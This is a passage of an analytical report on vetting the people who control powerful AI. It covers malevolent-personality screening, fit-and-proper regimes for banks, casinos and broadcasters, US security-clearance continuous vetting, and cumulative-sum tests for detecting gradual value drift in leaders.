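Althaus and Baumann begin with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whom they describe as highly narcissistic and, in different ways, sadistic. They argue that such people seek power more than others do and may be better at getting it. Once they have power, their personalities can affect events even when institutions and ideology matter more. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm.

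A reckless leader developing advanced AI might ignore warning signs, and a small group that controlled it might take over a country or the world and make its rule permanent. Some plans for making AI safe also rely on human feedback to shape the system, so Althaus and Baumann want to be sure that the people giving that feedback are not malevolent.

They admit that the evidence for parts of this argument is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and power may have made some of these leaders worse. But even if personality contributes only modestly to atrocities, keeping a few people with extreme traits away from very powerful technology could be worth a good deal of effort.

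These people are hard to identify. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous and manipulative but also self-controlled, so they avoid prison and never see a psychiatrist. Hare's checklist is badly suited to finding them. Eight of its items cover manipulation and lack of feeling, and someone with full marks on those eight and zero on the rest would score 16, well below the threshold of 30 and below the average male offender's score of about 22.

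Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures that a candidate cannot easily manipulate. They suggest ratings by former associates, thorough background checks and, eventually, brain measurements that could show whether someone feels pleasure or distress on seeing others in pain. They recognise that researchers would need to calibrate a brain test on people known to be malevolent, and that most of those available would be diagnosed psychopaths, who are unlike the self-controlled people the test is meant to find. They also found that existing tests that infer personality from how people perform a task, rather than from what they say about themselves, seem to have low validity.

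A trusted test could help even when many people already have suspicions. Many of Hitler's and Stalin's contemporaries distrusted them, but supporters could dismiss an accusation as slander, and the accuser risked punishment. Althaus and Baumann hope that an objective result would be harder to dismiss. That would require public trust in the test, which would be hard to gain if a quarter or fewer of its positive results were correct.

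### Predicting what people will do

A person can have one of these traits and never commit a particular act. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 245 samples with almost 44,000 people and found that job performance was worse among people with more Machiavellian or psychopathic traits. Poor performance is common enough to study this way, but seizing control of an AI system is too rare. During Babiak's research, the companies dismissed two managers for poor work, and neither had scored high for psychopathy.

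People with ordinary personalities may also do most of the harm, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 candidates have a dangerous trait and that one in 20 of those would misuse a powerful system, compared with one in 200 of everyone else. About five of the seven people who would misuse the system do not have the trait, even though it makes misuse ten times as likely. The test described above would reject 128 candidates and prevent about 30% of the misuse. These rates are invented, but if 4% of candidates have the trait, most of the misuse comes from people without it unless the trait multiplies the risk by more than 24.

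### Law, stigma and who controls the test

Babiak and colleagues write that companies rarely use measures of mental disorder, because they fear being sued or breaking privacy laws. The exceptions are jobs that are critical to public safety, such as policing and operating nuclear plants. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations before a job offer, and a test designed to reveal a mental disorder can count as one. An AI developer could argue that jobs with access to its most powerful systems are also critical to public safety, but it would need evidence that the test measured something relevant to the job.

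Althaus and Baumann also object on moral grounds that a test of character judges people for dispositions they may be unable to change, rather than for anything they have done. They also warn that governments could brand opponents as psychopaths. A false positive would do lasting damage if it became public, since few people would trust someone labelled a psychopath, even if most such labels were wrong. Employers could reduce this harm by keeping results confidential and recording specific conduct, such as lying to colleagues, instead of a diagnosis.

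But confidentiality makes it easier for a leader to suppress an unwelcome result. In Babiak's study, the managers usually chose who would rate them. A chief executive could go further by choosing the psychologist and deciding who saw the report. A board can more easily insist on an independent test before it appoints someone, because the candidate still needs its approval. It has much less power over a founder who controls the company, and voters rarely demand such a test from politicians.

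Even an honest, independent test is poorly suited to detecting value drift, because psychologists design trait tests to measure what stays fairly constant in a person. Repeated ratings by colleagues would have a better chance of detecting it, especially if the raters were asked about specific decisions and included people who had left. Former colleagues matter because employees of abusive bosses often find another job instead of reporting them, according to Medical Xpress.

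## Fit-and-proper tests for people who lead banks, casinos and broadcasters

Regulators in banking, gambling and broadcasting have some of the power over founders and owners that company boards often lack. A regulator must be satisfied that the people who own or run the business are honest and competent. If they are not, it can remove them or take away the licence. These fit-and-proper tests are among the few kinds of vetting that apply to owners and leaders as well as staff.

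| | British banks | Casinos in Victoria, Australia | British broadcasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the test | Each senior manager, by name | The operator and its close associates | The licence holder, usually a company |
| Standard | Honesty, integrity and reputation; competence; financial soundness | Character, honesty and integrity | "Fit and proper", which the Broadcasting Acts do not define |
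| Who must make the case | The applicant before appointment; the regulator for a later ban | The applicant at first; the regulator for later action | The applicant at first; afterwards the regulator need only stop being satisfied |
| Later review | Yearly, by the bank | Every few years, and by special inquiry | At any time |
| Main sanctions | Fine or ban for the individual | Censure, fine, new conditions, or suspension or loss of the licence | Loss of the licence |

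An applicant who has to persuade the regulator is in a weaker position than a defendant in court, because doubt counts against the applicant. Once someone is in post, the regulator usually has to justify removing them.

### Bank directors in the euro area

The European Central Bank decides whether people are fit to be directors of the euro area's largest banks. The number of these banks it supervises has been 112 since January 2026. It considers each person's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. In 2025 it took an average of 113 days to decide. About two-thirds of the cases concerned board members who oversee management, and a quarter concerned executives.

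| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases notified | 1,557 | 1,672 |
| Decisions with requirements attached | 14.5% | 9.15% |
| Conditions | 55 | 27 |
| Obligations | 151 | 122 |
| Recommendations | 20 | 4 |

The ECB had concerns about 41% of the candidates it assessed in 2025, most often about their time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. When the ECB signals that it may refuse a candidate, the bank that proposed them usually withdraws the application. This happened 30 times in 2025, in about 1.8% of cases. The ECB did not report how many candidates it approved or formally refused. As with the removals from nuclear duty, the number of withdrawals alone does not measure how well the test works.

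Buyers of large shareholdings in banks face a similar assessment. In 2025 the ECB received 110 notifications from people and companies that wanted to acquire or increase such a holding, and three of them withdrew after a negative assessment.

The number of directors' cases fell by about 1,000 between 2023 and 2024, mainly because Italy stopped requiring a new assessment when a bank reappoints a director, unless important new facts have emerged. This saves work, but reappointment was one of the few fixed occasions for a regulator to reassess someone who had been in power for years. A gradual change in that person's values may never produce a new fact that would trigger an assessment. The ECB also received 155 whistleblower reports within its remit in 2025, and 80% of them concerned governance, including the fitness of directors.

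### Paul Flowers at the Co-operative Bank

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, chaired Britain's Co-operative Bank from April 2010 to June 2013. The bank then needed a rescue that cost some of its bondholders money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned him from the industry in its *Final Notice* (2018). According to that order, the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had approved him as a non-executive director in May 2009. The FSA never formally approved him as chair, because its rules did not require approval for that post.

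Two fairly junior officials interviewed Flowers in 2009. Before Flowers became chair, Clive Adamson, a senior supervisor, chose to meet him for about an hour, along with two of Adamson's colleagues. The Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2014) records what Adamson told MPs about the meeting. He agreed that Flowers knew less about the technical side of banking than any other candidate he had seen for such posts. But the bank had a large and unruly board, and Adamson thought Flowers could control it. They agreed that two deputy chairs with financial experience would make up for Flowers's lack of technical knowledge, and Flowers suggested who they should be.

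The bank's parent, the Co-op Group, had chosen Flowers from four candidates after a psychometric test and an interview with three of its board members, who all backed him. The FSA's own checks covered criminal records and past dealings with regulators. The FSA expected the Co-op to research its candidate's background, but Adamson saw no evidence that it had.

When Flowers later appeared before the committee, he did not know even roughly how large his bank was. Adamson said that when they met in 2010, Flowers had been more articulate and had seemed to understand the bank's problems. The committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, found that hard to believe. Either Flowers had declined in office or Adamson had misjudged him. The FSA could not easily tell which, because it did not formally supervise individuals after they took up their posts.

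In July 2011 the bank formally warned Flowers for calling a premium-rate chat line on his work phone. He later used his work email to discuss buying and taking illegal drugs. Adamson said nobody inside or outside the bank had told the regulator about some of this misconduct.

The FCA banned Flowers in March 2018, almost five years after he left. It cited the phone calls, the emails and a 2014 conviction for drug possession as evidence that he lacked integrity. Mondaq's *The FCA prohibits Paul Flowers*, a legal commentary, notes that the regulator made no finding about his competence. Yet the Treasury Committee had concluded that his lack of financial experience made him unsuitable from the start, according to IBTimes UK's *Co-op is closing branches and cutting jobs*. A regulator can justify a ban with records of calls and emails much more easily than it can prove poor judgement.

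Flowers may have been good at chairing the board, the part of the job for which Adamson had accepted him. The committee heard that he did this well, but Andrew Bailey, then Britain's chief banking supervisor, called his record "distinctly mixed", according to The Herald. Outsiders cannot easily check how the regulator reached its decision. When a member of the public requested records about his approval, the ICO, Britain's information regulator, ruled in *Financial Conduct Authority* (2014) that financial secrecy law allowed the FCA to withhold most of them.

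### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

The FSA had begun to toughen its interviews in 2010. Adamson told MPs that about one in ten candidates for influential posts withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and one in five over the next three years. But he accepted that part of the old system had been a box-ticking exercise.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced that system for banks in 2016. Chairs now need the regulator's approval, as chief executives do. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows whom to question when something goes wrong. It can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, but it must prove that failure. Banks must also consider every year whether their senior managers are still fit for their posts.

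In July 2025 the Treasury and the two financial regulators proposed to lighten these rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had found "widespread appetite to streamline the regime", according to its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, references from former employers, statements of responsibilities and the "12-week rule", under which a firm can temporarily fill a senior post without prior approval.

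Most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). One set, on non-financial misconduct such as bullying, was due on 1 September. A second phase requires Parliament to amend the law.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes cutting the regulators' deadline for deciding applications from three months to two. The FCA (2026) reports that it already decides 94.7% of applications within two months, and that the PRA decides 98%. The new deadline would therefore mostly affect the few slow cases, which probably include the candidates the regulators doubt most.

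An industry's support for lighter rules does not prove that it has captured its regulator, since some of the old paperwork may have achieved little. But banks have more reason than their customers to take part in a consultation on how regulators vet bankers, and regulators rely on banks for much of what they know about a candidate.

### Crown's casinos and James Packer

Casino regulators look more broadly at character and associates. In Nevada, applicants for a gaming licence must prove that they are of good character, honesty and integrity, and the state examines their habits and the people they associate with. Anyone who acquires more than 10% of the voting shares in a public company that owns a casino must also apply to be found suitable.

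In Australia, a similar test led to a change of leadership at Crown Resorts, the country's largest casino company. The New South Wales regulator asked a retired judge, Patricia Bergin, whether Crown was fit to run a new casino in Sydney. During the inquiry, Crown admitted that criminals had probably laundered money through its accounts, The New Daily (2021) reported. In February 2021 Bergin found the company "quite unsuitable" unless it replaced its chief executive, Ken Barton, and restructured its board, according to the Macau Daily Times. Barton resigned within a week.

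The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, which the state of Victoria held later that year, says Bergin described a suitable person as one with "high standards of conduct" who keeps to them under pressure. An employer would want to know how a principal behaves under pressure, but a regulator can rarely observe this beforehand. The commission writes that assessors typically look for past misconduct, such as misleading a regulator, and consider what it implies. This works better for people with a long record than for people who have only recently gained power.

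Bergin also criticised James Packer, a billionaire who influenced Crown through his large shareholding. She proposed that the law stop anyone from holding more than 10% of a casino company, as Monash Lens' *'Not suitable'* explains, and that Crown disclose any agreement to share confidential information with Packer. An ownership limit is a practical way to reduce the power of a founder or dominant shareholder whom nobody can dismiss, because it doesn't require proof of bad character.

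In Melbourne the misconduct had lasted much longer. The Royal Commission, in *The path to suitability*, found that Crown had behaved disgracefully for more than a decade and was unfit to hold its licence there. Victoria's regulator had been reviewing the licence since the 1990s and published its third three-yearly review in 2003, but these regular reviews did not prevent the misconduct.

The regulator could cancel, suspend or amend an unsuitable operator's licence, censure the operator or fine it up to A$1 million. The fine was small for a company of Crown's size, and closing the casino would have harmed thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong. Victoria instead let Crown continue under a special manager with power to oversee it. Packer sold his shares in 2022, when the investment company Blackstone bought Crown.

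### Sky and RT

Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, must do all it can to revoke a broadcaster's licence if it is no longer satisfied that the broadcaster is fit and proper to hold it. It can consider new evidence at any time and does not have to wait for a conviction. But it normally judges a company, and can consider a director or shareholder only for their influence on that company.

This made a difference in 2012, when Ofcom reviewed British Sky Broadcasting (Sky) after journalists at a newspaper company had hacked people's phones. News Corporation owned the newspaper company and about 40% of Sky's parent. James Murdoch had chaired both the newspaper company and Sky's parent.

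Ofcom's *Decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* found that Murdoch's conduct at the newspaper company had repeatedly fallen short of what the regulator expected of a chief executive and chairman. In 2008, for example, he agreed to pay at least £425,000 in damages to settle a hacking claim. This was 70% more than the highest sum the company's senior barrister had thought likely, but he did not ask to read the barrister's opinion. Ofcom did not find that he had deliberately done wrong or knowingly joined a cover-up.

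Sky kept its licences. Ofcom had no evidence that Sky was involved in the newspapers' wrongdoing, and thought Sky had a good record as a broadcaster. Murdoch was no longer chairman, and he was one of 14 directors, most of whom had no role linked to News Corporation. Ofcom left Sky's board and shareholders to decide whether he should remain a director. According to a commentary published by the LSE, the case was the first in which Ofcom gave a view on directors' duties, even though it had no power to declare Murdoch unfit. Flowers, by contrast, lost the right to work in finance over much less consequential conduct, because the FCA could judge him as an individual.

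Ofcom revoked the licences of the Russian state-funded channel RT on 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ofcom's *Notice of a decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* (2022) explains that the threshold for finding a broadcaster unfit is high, because such a finding requires Ofcom to revoke the licence, which restricts free expression. RT had broken broadcasting rules 15 times by 2017 and seven more times in 2018. The 2018 breaches led to a £200,000 fine, and RT then went almost four years without another breach.

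Ofcom had not finished any of its 29 investigations into RT's coverage of the war. Its fit-and-proper decision relied heavily on RT's funding from the Russian state and on a new Russian law that could send journalists to prison for up to 15 years for what the authorities called false information about the army. RT could hardly report the war impartially under those conditions, whatever the character of its managers.

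Ofcom also decided quickly. It gave RT two days to respond to its proposal, then extended the deadline to a week. RT complained that this was too short and did not attend a hearing. The urgency is questionable because RT had already stopped broadcasting on regulated British services, although Ofcom argued that it could return at any time. Ofcom later found breaches in all 29 investigations, which supports its prediction, though Ofcom made both judgements itself.

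Ofcom acknowledged that many state-funded channels would fail the fit-and-proper test if it always treated their governments' conduct as decisive, and it justified the RT decision as exceptional. A regulator with weaker reasons could use the same broad standard against a channel its government disliked. Governments have used other vetting powers against their opponents.

### A test for heads of AI companies

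In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI to get a licence from an independent body. To keep it, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report harmful incidents. These conditions cover the company's conduct, so it could meet them without anyone assessing the people who control it, such as its founder.

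A body that licenses AI companies could add a fit-and-proper test. As bank regulators do, it could require each company to name the person responsible for protecting its model weights, and it could require its own approval before that person takes the role. A continuing duty like Ofcom's would let the body act on new evidence without waiting for a crime. It could also examine large shareholders, as casino regulators do, which would matter where a founder's power comes from shares rather than a job title.

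The licensing body would still have to decide what counts as unfitness. "Honesty" and "integrity" are broad enough to cover many kinds of misconduct, but two regulators could apply them differently to the same person. These criteria may also miss value drift, since a truthful and competent leader could come to believe that nobody else should have a say over the company's most powerful systems. The regulator would depend on the company for many of the records needed to notice this change.

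Removing an unfit founder could be difficult too. A bank can usually find another chair, but an AI company's investors and senior engineers may have joined because of its founder, and some might leave with them. The regulator might then hesitate, as Victoria did with Crown, to use its strongest sanction. The test would not cover heads of government, who often choose the people who run the regulator.

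## Security clearances and the detection of change after people are trusted

Bank and casino regulators scrutinize people most closely before they take up a post, whereas the US government keeps checking people for as long as they hold a security clearance. Since June 2026 it has done this almost entirely with automatic record checks, which cover several million people. These checks are good at finding arrests and debts, but a change in someone's values may leave no record.

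### How someone gets a clearance

A government agency or a company with classified contracts has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, crimes, drug use and some mental health conditions, and lying on it is a crime.

Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and government records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the candidate and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

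An adjudicator then applies 13 guidelines, working mainly from the file. The last column of the table below shows which of the government's automatic checks could reveal each problem later.

| Guideline | Example of a concern | Automatic check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States | Support for violent overthrow of the government | Terrorism databases, for known links |
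| Foreign influence | Close relatives who work for a foreign state | Foreign travel, in part |
| Foreign preference | Acting for another country's interests | Foreign travel, in part |
| Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes someone to blackmail | Arrest records only |
| Personal conduct | Lying to investigators | Very little |
| Finances | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Credit and financial records |
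| Alcohol | Drink-driving | Arrest records |
| Drugs | Continued illegal use | Arrest records |
| Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement | None |
| Criminal conduct | Assault or theft | Arrest and court records |
| Handling protected information | Taking secret papers home | None |
| Outside activities | Paid work for a foreign company | Very little |
| Use of information technology | Unauthorised access to a computer | None |

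Adjudicators must consider the "whole person", and no single fact decides most cases. They look at how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether they acted freely, whether they have changed since, and whether someone could use the conduct to put pressure on them. Any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. Candour can matter more than the original conduct. ClearanceJobs reports that most drug-related denials in 2025 involved people who had hidden their use or said they would continue it because their state allowed it.

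The director of the Defense Department's hearings office said in March 2026 that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors. His office also checks the letters that set out the government's case against a contractor's clearance. In one year it reviewed 1,024 letters and rejected 90, about 9%, for factual or legal errors.

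Allegiance is the guideline closest to a person's values, but adjudicators seem to use it rarely. ClearanceJobsBlog's *security clearance reform* counted only two cases involving it at the hearings office in one year. In one, a contractor got a clearance despite an interest in the QAnon conspiracy movement and a militia group. This restraint protects people from losing their jobs over their opinions, but also gives officials little practice in judging whether someone's values have become dangerous.

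Many people start work before their investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the body running the government's vetting reforms, estimates that about 80% of workers don't have to wait for a final decision, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. Early starts carry some risk. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1988) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was hiring about 99% of its new staff before clearing them. About 10% of the people it had hired this way since 1983 left after investigators found drug, financial or other serious problems.

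### From periodic reviews to automatic checks

For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders on a fixed schedule, every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret, according to the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Someone with a Secret clearance could therefore get into serious trouble a year after one review and not be reviewed again for nine years.

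Some agencies did even less. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not routinely reinvestigate the 47% of clearance holders who had lower-level clearances. When it reinvestigated the others, it found that some had histories of child molestation, drug abuse and crime. Reinvestigating all clearance holders would have cost about $168,000 at first and $48,000 a year afterwards, and the agency's budget was about $450 million.

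The government has replaced this schedule with automatic checks that can run at any time, which it calls continuous vetting. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven kinds of data: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. When a check produces an alert, staff first confirm that it is valid and concerns the right person. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps access. They can also help the person deal with the problem, such as a debt, before it gets worse.

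Automatic checks can reveal a crime much sooner than periodic reinvestigations. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes a case in which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency received an alert about an attempted murder warrant the day after the incident. Police arrested the suspect, who lost access to classified information. The suspect's next scheduled reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

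DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, as DCSA (2026) announced in May. According to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide for people with clearances, an executive order still requires reinvestigations, but since 2020 the government has accepted enrolment in a suitable continuous vetting programme as compliance.

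The figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), its supplement, and *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole vetted workforce enrolled | 72% (July–September 2025) | 78% (April–June 2026) |
| Share enrolled in public-trust jobs without access to secrets | 27% (July–September 2025) | 54% (April–June 2026) |
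| Periodic reinvestigations scheduled in a quarter | 7,716 (January–March 2025) | 73 (April–June 2026) |
| Alerts needing review in a quarter | About 30,000 (fiscal year 2023) | Over 100,000 (April–June 2025) |
| Alert cases awaiting further investigation | 9,000 (start of April–June 2026) | 27,000 (end of that quarter) |

The people with access to the most sensitive information are already enrolled in continuous vetting, so the gaps are mostly among other staff. The council expects to cover everyone by September 2028, but it rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to the vetting are late. The computer system meant to run the checks was due in 2019, and agencies still depend on older systems.

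The number of alerts may have fallen since the summer of 2025. The council publishes recent totals only in a bar chart without figures. Jones measured the bars and estimated that alerts about problems nobody had reported fell from about 125,000 in July–September 2025 to about 53,000 in January–March 2026. The council gives no reason for the fall.

### What an alert means

Alerts are fairly common. Jones reports 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. If alerts occurred at random, a person would have about a 60% chance of at least one over a 20-year career.

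Most of these alerts are harmless because serious betrayal is rare. Suppose again that one employee in 10,000 commits a serious betrayal each year. The same 10,000 people would produce about 450 alerts a year, so even if every betrayal set one off, only about one alert in 450 would concern a betrayer. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and classed 92% as low risk and 2% as high risk, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. The department probably counts alerts more broadly than the council does, since its total is several times larger than GAO's figure for the whole government.

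False alarms cause problems here too. Contractors told officials in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes.

Neither of the council's two reports gives the most useful figures, which would be how many people lost their clearances because of an alert and how many of those decisions were right. Other figures are unreliable. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had supplied for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. According to the data GAO published with the audit, the share was 86% for the continuous vetting statistics, which covered how long agencies took to confirm an alert and to remove someone's access.

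Officials have also paid more attention to speed than to results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, told GAO that it used its data to assess progress only on timeliness. An earlier GAO review found that the office had not decided how to measure the performance of continuous evaluation. Continuous vetting finds arrests and debts sooner than the old reviews did, but nobody has published evidence that it prevents betrayals.

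### Spies who passed and colleagues who kept quiet

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and went on spying until his arrest in 1994. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989, after Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, but the CIA was slow to follow up. Automatic checks on financial activity might have caught him sooner if someone had acted on the alert.

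Those checks would have been much less useful against Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001. She objected to American policy in Central America and took almost no money. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, but an investigator interviewed her and did not pursue the matter.

Cuba recruited Montes before she joined the agency, so a better initial investigation might have kept her out. Ames, like most known insiders, turned only after he joined, so no initial investigation could have caught him.

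Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of his unit knew enough to report him to security officials but deliberately withheld part of what they knew, partly because they feared the officials would overreact.

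Nobody can count the concerns that people keep to themselves about colleagues, so it is hard to say how often this happens. There is better evidence on whether people report their own problems, which the rules require. In part of fiscal year 2021, DCSA received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, and 8,000 of those contractors had not reported the problem first, according to ClearanceJobsBlog's *Security Clearance Process*. That is 57%, although the blog gives the share as 48%. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money.

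The council's chart separates alerts about new problems from alerts about problems that the person or someone else had already reported. It doesn't separate colleagues' reports from self-reports, so it cannot show whether colleagues are reporting problems. A simple improvement would be to count colleagues' reports and compare that count with the number of problems discovered in other ways.

Colleagues are likely to be even less useful for detecting value drift. Teixeira's supervisors had specific incidents to report, but someone who works with a gradually changing chief executive may have only an impression that he listens less than he used to, and few people would report that to a security office.

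### How a cumulative sum detects slow change

Factories had a similar problem with machines that went slightly out of adjustment. Each part looked acceptable, but the average was wrong. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the small deviations until their total was too large to attribute to chance. In principle, an organisation could use this method, called the cumulative-sum test, to detect small, persistent changes in people's behaviour.

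Suppose that an organisation scores a trusted person every month on some measure of their values, where a higher score is more worrying. It first records the person's normal average and how much the scores usually vary around it. The standard deviation expresses that usual variation. Each new score, x(t), is the number of standard deviations above or below the original average. The running total is:

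S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Each month the organisation adds the new score to last month's total and subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary variation does not build up. If the result is negative, it sets the total to zero, so that a long run of good months cannot hide a later change. It raises an alarm when the total, S(t), exceeds a threshold, h.

With k = 0.5, for example, monthly scores of 0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4 would give totals of 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.2, all well below a sensible threshold.

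The best value of k is about half the change that the organisation wants to detect. It then chooses h to limit false alarms. A formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives the approximate average number of months before an alarm:

months ≈ [exp(−2db) + 2db − 1] / (2d²)

Here d is the person's true change minus k, and b is h + 1.166. When d is zero, the formula gives b². It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that chance variation in one month has no effect on the next month's scores.

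The table uses two versions of the test. Each gives an average of one false alarm per 1,000 months when the person has not changed.

| Lasting change in the person's average score | Test for large changes (k = 0.5, h = 5.06) | Test for small changes (k = 0.1, h = 14.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 months | 1,000 months |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 207 months | 111 months |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 39 months | 37 months |
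| 1 standard deviation | 10 months | 17 months |

A change of one standard deviation takes about 10 months to detect with the test designed for it. A change of 0.2 standard deviations takes more than nine years even with the more sensitive test, and many people would have left the job by then. An organisation could detect changes sooner by lowering the threshold, but it would have more false alarms. It could also reduce the random variation in the scores, for example by using more raters, so that the same change in a person equalled more standard deviations.

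At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 months of testing each person, a single person would have a false alarm about once every 83 years, an organisation that tested ten principals would get about one every eight years, and an organisation that tested 500 operators would get about six a year.

The test also suits principals because it compares people with their own past, so it needs many scores for each person but not many people. A board could track a single chief executive for years, but it would not know how well a high score predicted harm.

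Real scores would probably break some of the formula's assumptions. Raters tend to repeat their opinions from month to month, and a hard quarter could raise several scores in a row. Both would cause more false alarms than the table shows. The organisation would also have to estimate the original average from a limited number of months, and an error in that estimate would look like a change in the person.

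### Why a yearly baseline hides drift

The choice of baseline matters as much as the test. If a person's average score rises by 0.01 standard deviations every month, after ten years it will be 1.2 standard deviations higher, a large change.

If the organisation keeps comparing the person with their first year in the post, the difference grows every month, and the more sensitive test in the table would typically raise an alarm after roughly five years. If the organisation instead compares each year with the one before, the average difference stays at 0.12 however long the drift continues. That is much smaller than the typical random error in an average of 12 monthly scores, which is about 0.29.

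Resetting the total to zero each year makes gradual change even harder to detect. To reach a threshold of 14.8 within 12 months, the scores must average more than 1.3 standard deviations above the baseline. Someone could change by a smaller amount every year and pass every annual review.

Many ordinary reviews have this fault. A supervisor who checks whether an employee has changed since the last review is comparing two points at which the employee was similar. The five-year questionnaire for contractors allows a longer comparison, but it mainly covers events. An organisation that wants to detect drift should keep the original record and compare every later one with it. This takes almost no extra work and doesn't require statistics.

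An old baseline has its own drawback, because jobs and circumstances change. A chief executive who starts with 50 employees and later has 5,000 will need to delegate more and may properly keep more secrets, so some of the difference from year one would reflect the job. Reviewers would need to judge which changes the job explains, and the person under review will usually be able to offer an explanation.

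### Why debts, arrests and travel are poor measures of values

Even an excellent test can detect only what it measures. Continuous vetting uses debts, arrests and travel because databases already record them. These records can reveal that someone needs money, has broken the law or might be meeting a foreign handler, but not whether that person has come to believe that nobody should be able to overrule their decisions.

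Debt or an arrest is also weak evidence that someone has become less trustworthy. Medical bills can put an honest person into debt, and someone may be arrested at a protest for acting on principles they have held for years. Wealth hides some warning signs, since a rich founder is unlikely to miss a loan payment.

Detection is much slower when the indicator being monitored is only weakly linked to a person's values. Suppose that when someone's values change by a full standard deviation, their financial score moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. A direct measure of values would detect the change in about 10 months, but the financial score would take about nine years. Most people's arrest records are also blank every month, so there are no small deviations to add up before the first serious event.

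Software that analyses how staff use their computers can collect far more data than this, but it records only behaviour. A principal whose values have changed may keep using the same systems in the same way.

### Measuring values more directly

An organisation could ask a trusted person to judge the same set of cases when they take the job and at regular intervals afterwards. One case might be a chief executive skipping a safety test to beat a rival. Another might be the head of a company reading employees' private messages to find out who leaked a document. The person would mark each action as acceptable or unacceptable and give a reason.

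The direction of the changes would be more informative than their number. Suppose someone judges 40 cases and later changes six answers. If the person were merely inconsistent, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" would be one in 64. That pattern would be a good reason to talk to the person but a poor reason to dismiss them, because if 640 people whose views hadn't changed each altered six answers at random, about ten would show it.

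People taking the Defining Issues Test read a fixed set of moral dilemmas and rank the considerations that matter in each. Psychologists have given the test to students before and after courses to study how they change. This makes it plausible that repeated cases can detect change, at least in the average of a group. But the test measures moral reasoning, and someone can reason well about a dilemma and still abuse their power.

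The main difficulty, as with personality questionnaires, would be that people could fake their answers, especially if they remembered their earlier ones. An organisation could draw new cases of the same kind from a large pool, but it would first have to show that people judge the old and new cases alike. It could also ask an outside panel to read anonymised summaries of a chief executive's real decisions from different years, in random order, and rate how far each decision removed a check on the chief executive's power. The chief executive could not fake these ratings with careful answers, but someone would have to make sure that the summaries were honest.

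Dated written commitments are simpler. Before taking a post, a person could write down which powers they would never use, who should be able to overrule them and what would be a good reason to resign. A later reviewer would compare these promises with what the person did. The reviewer could check a specific promise such as "I will not dismiss a member of the safety board without a vote of the other members", but not a vague one such as "I will act responsibly".

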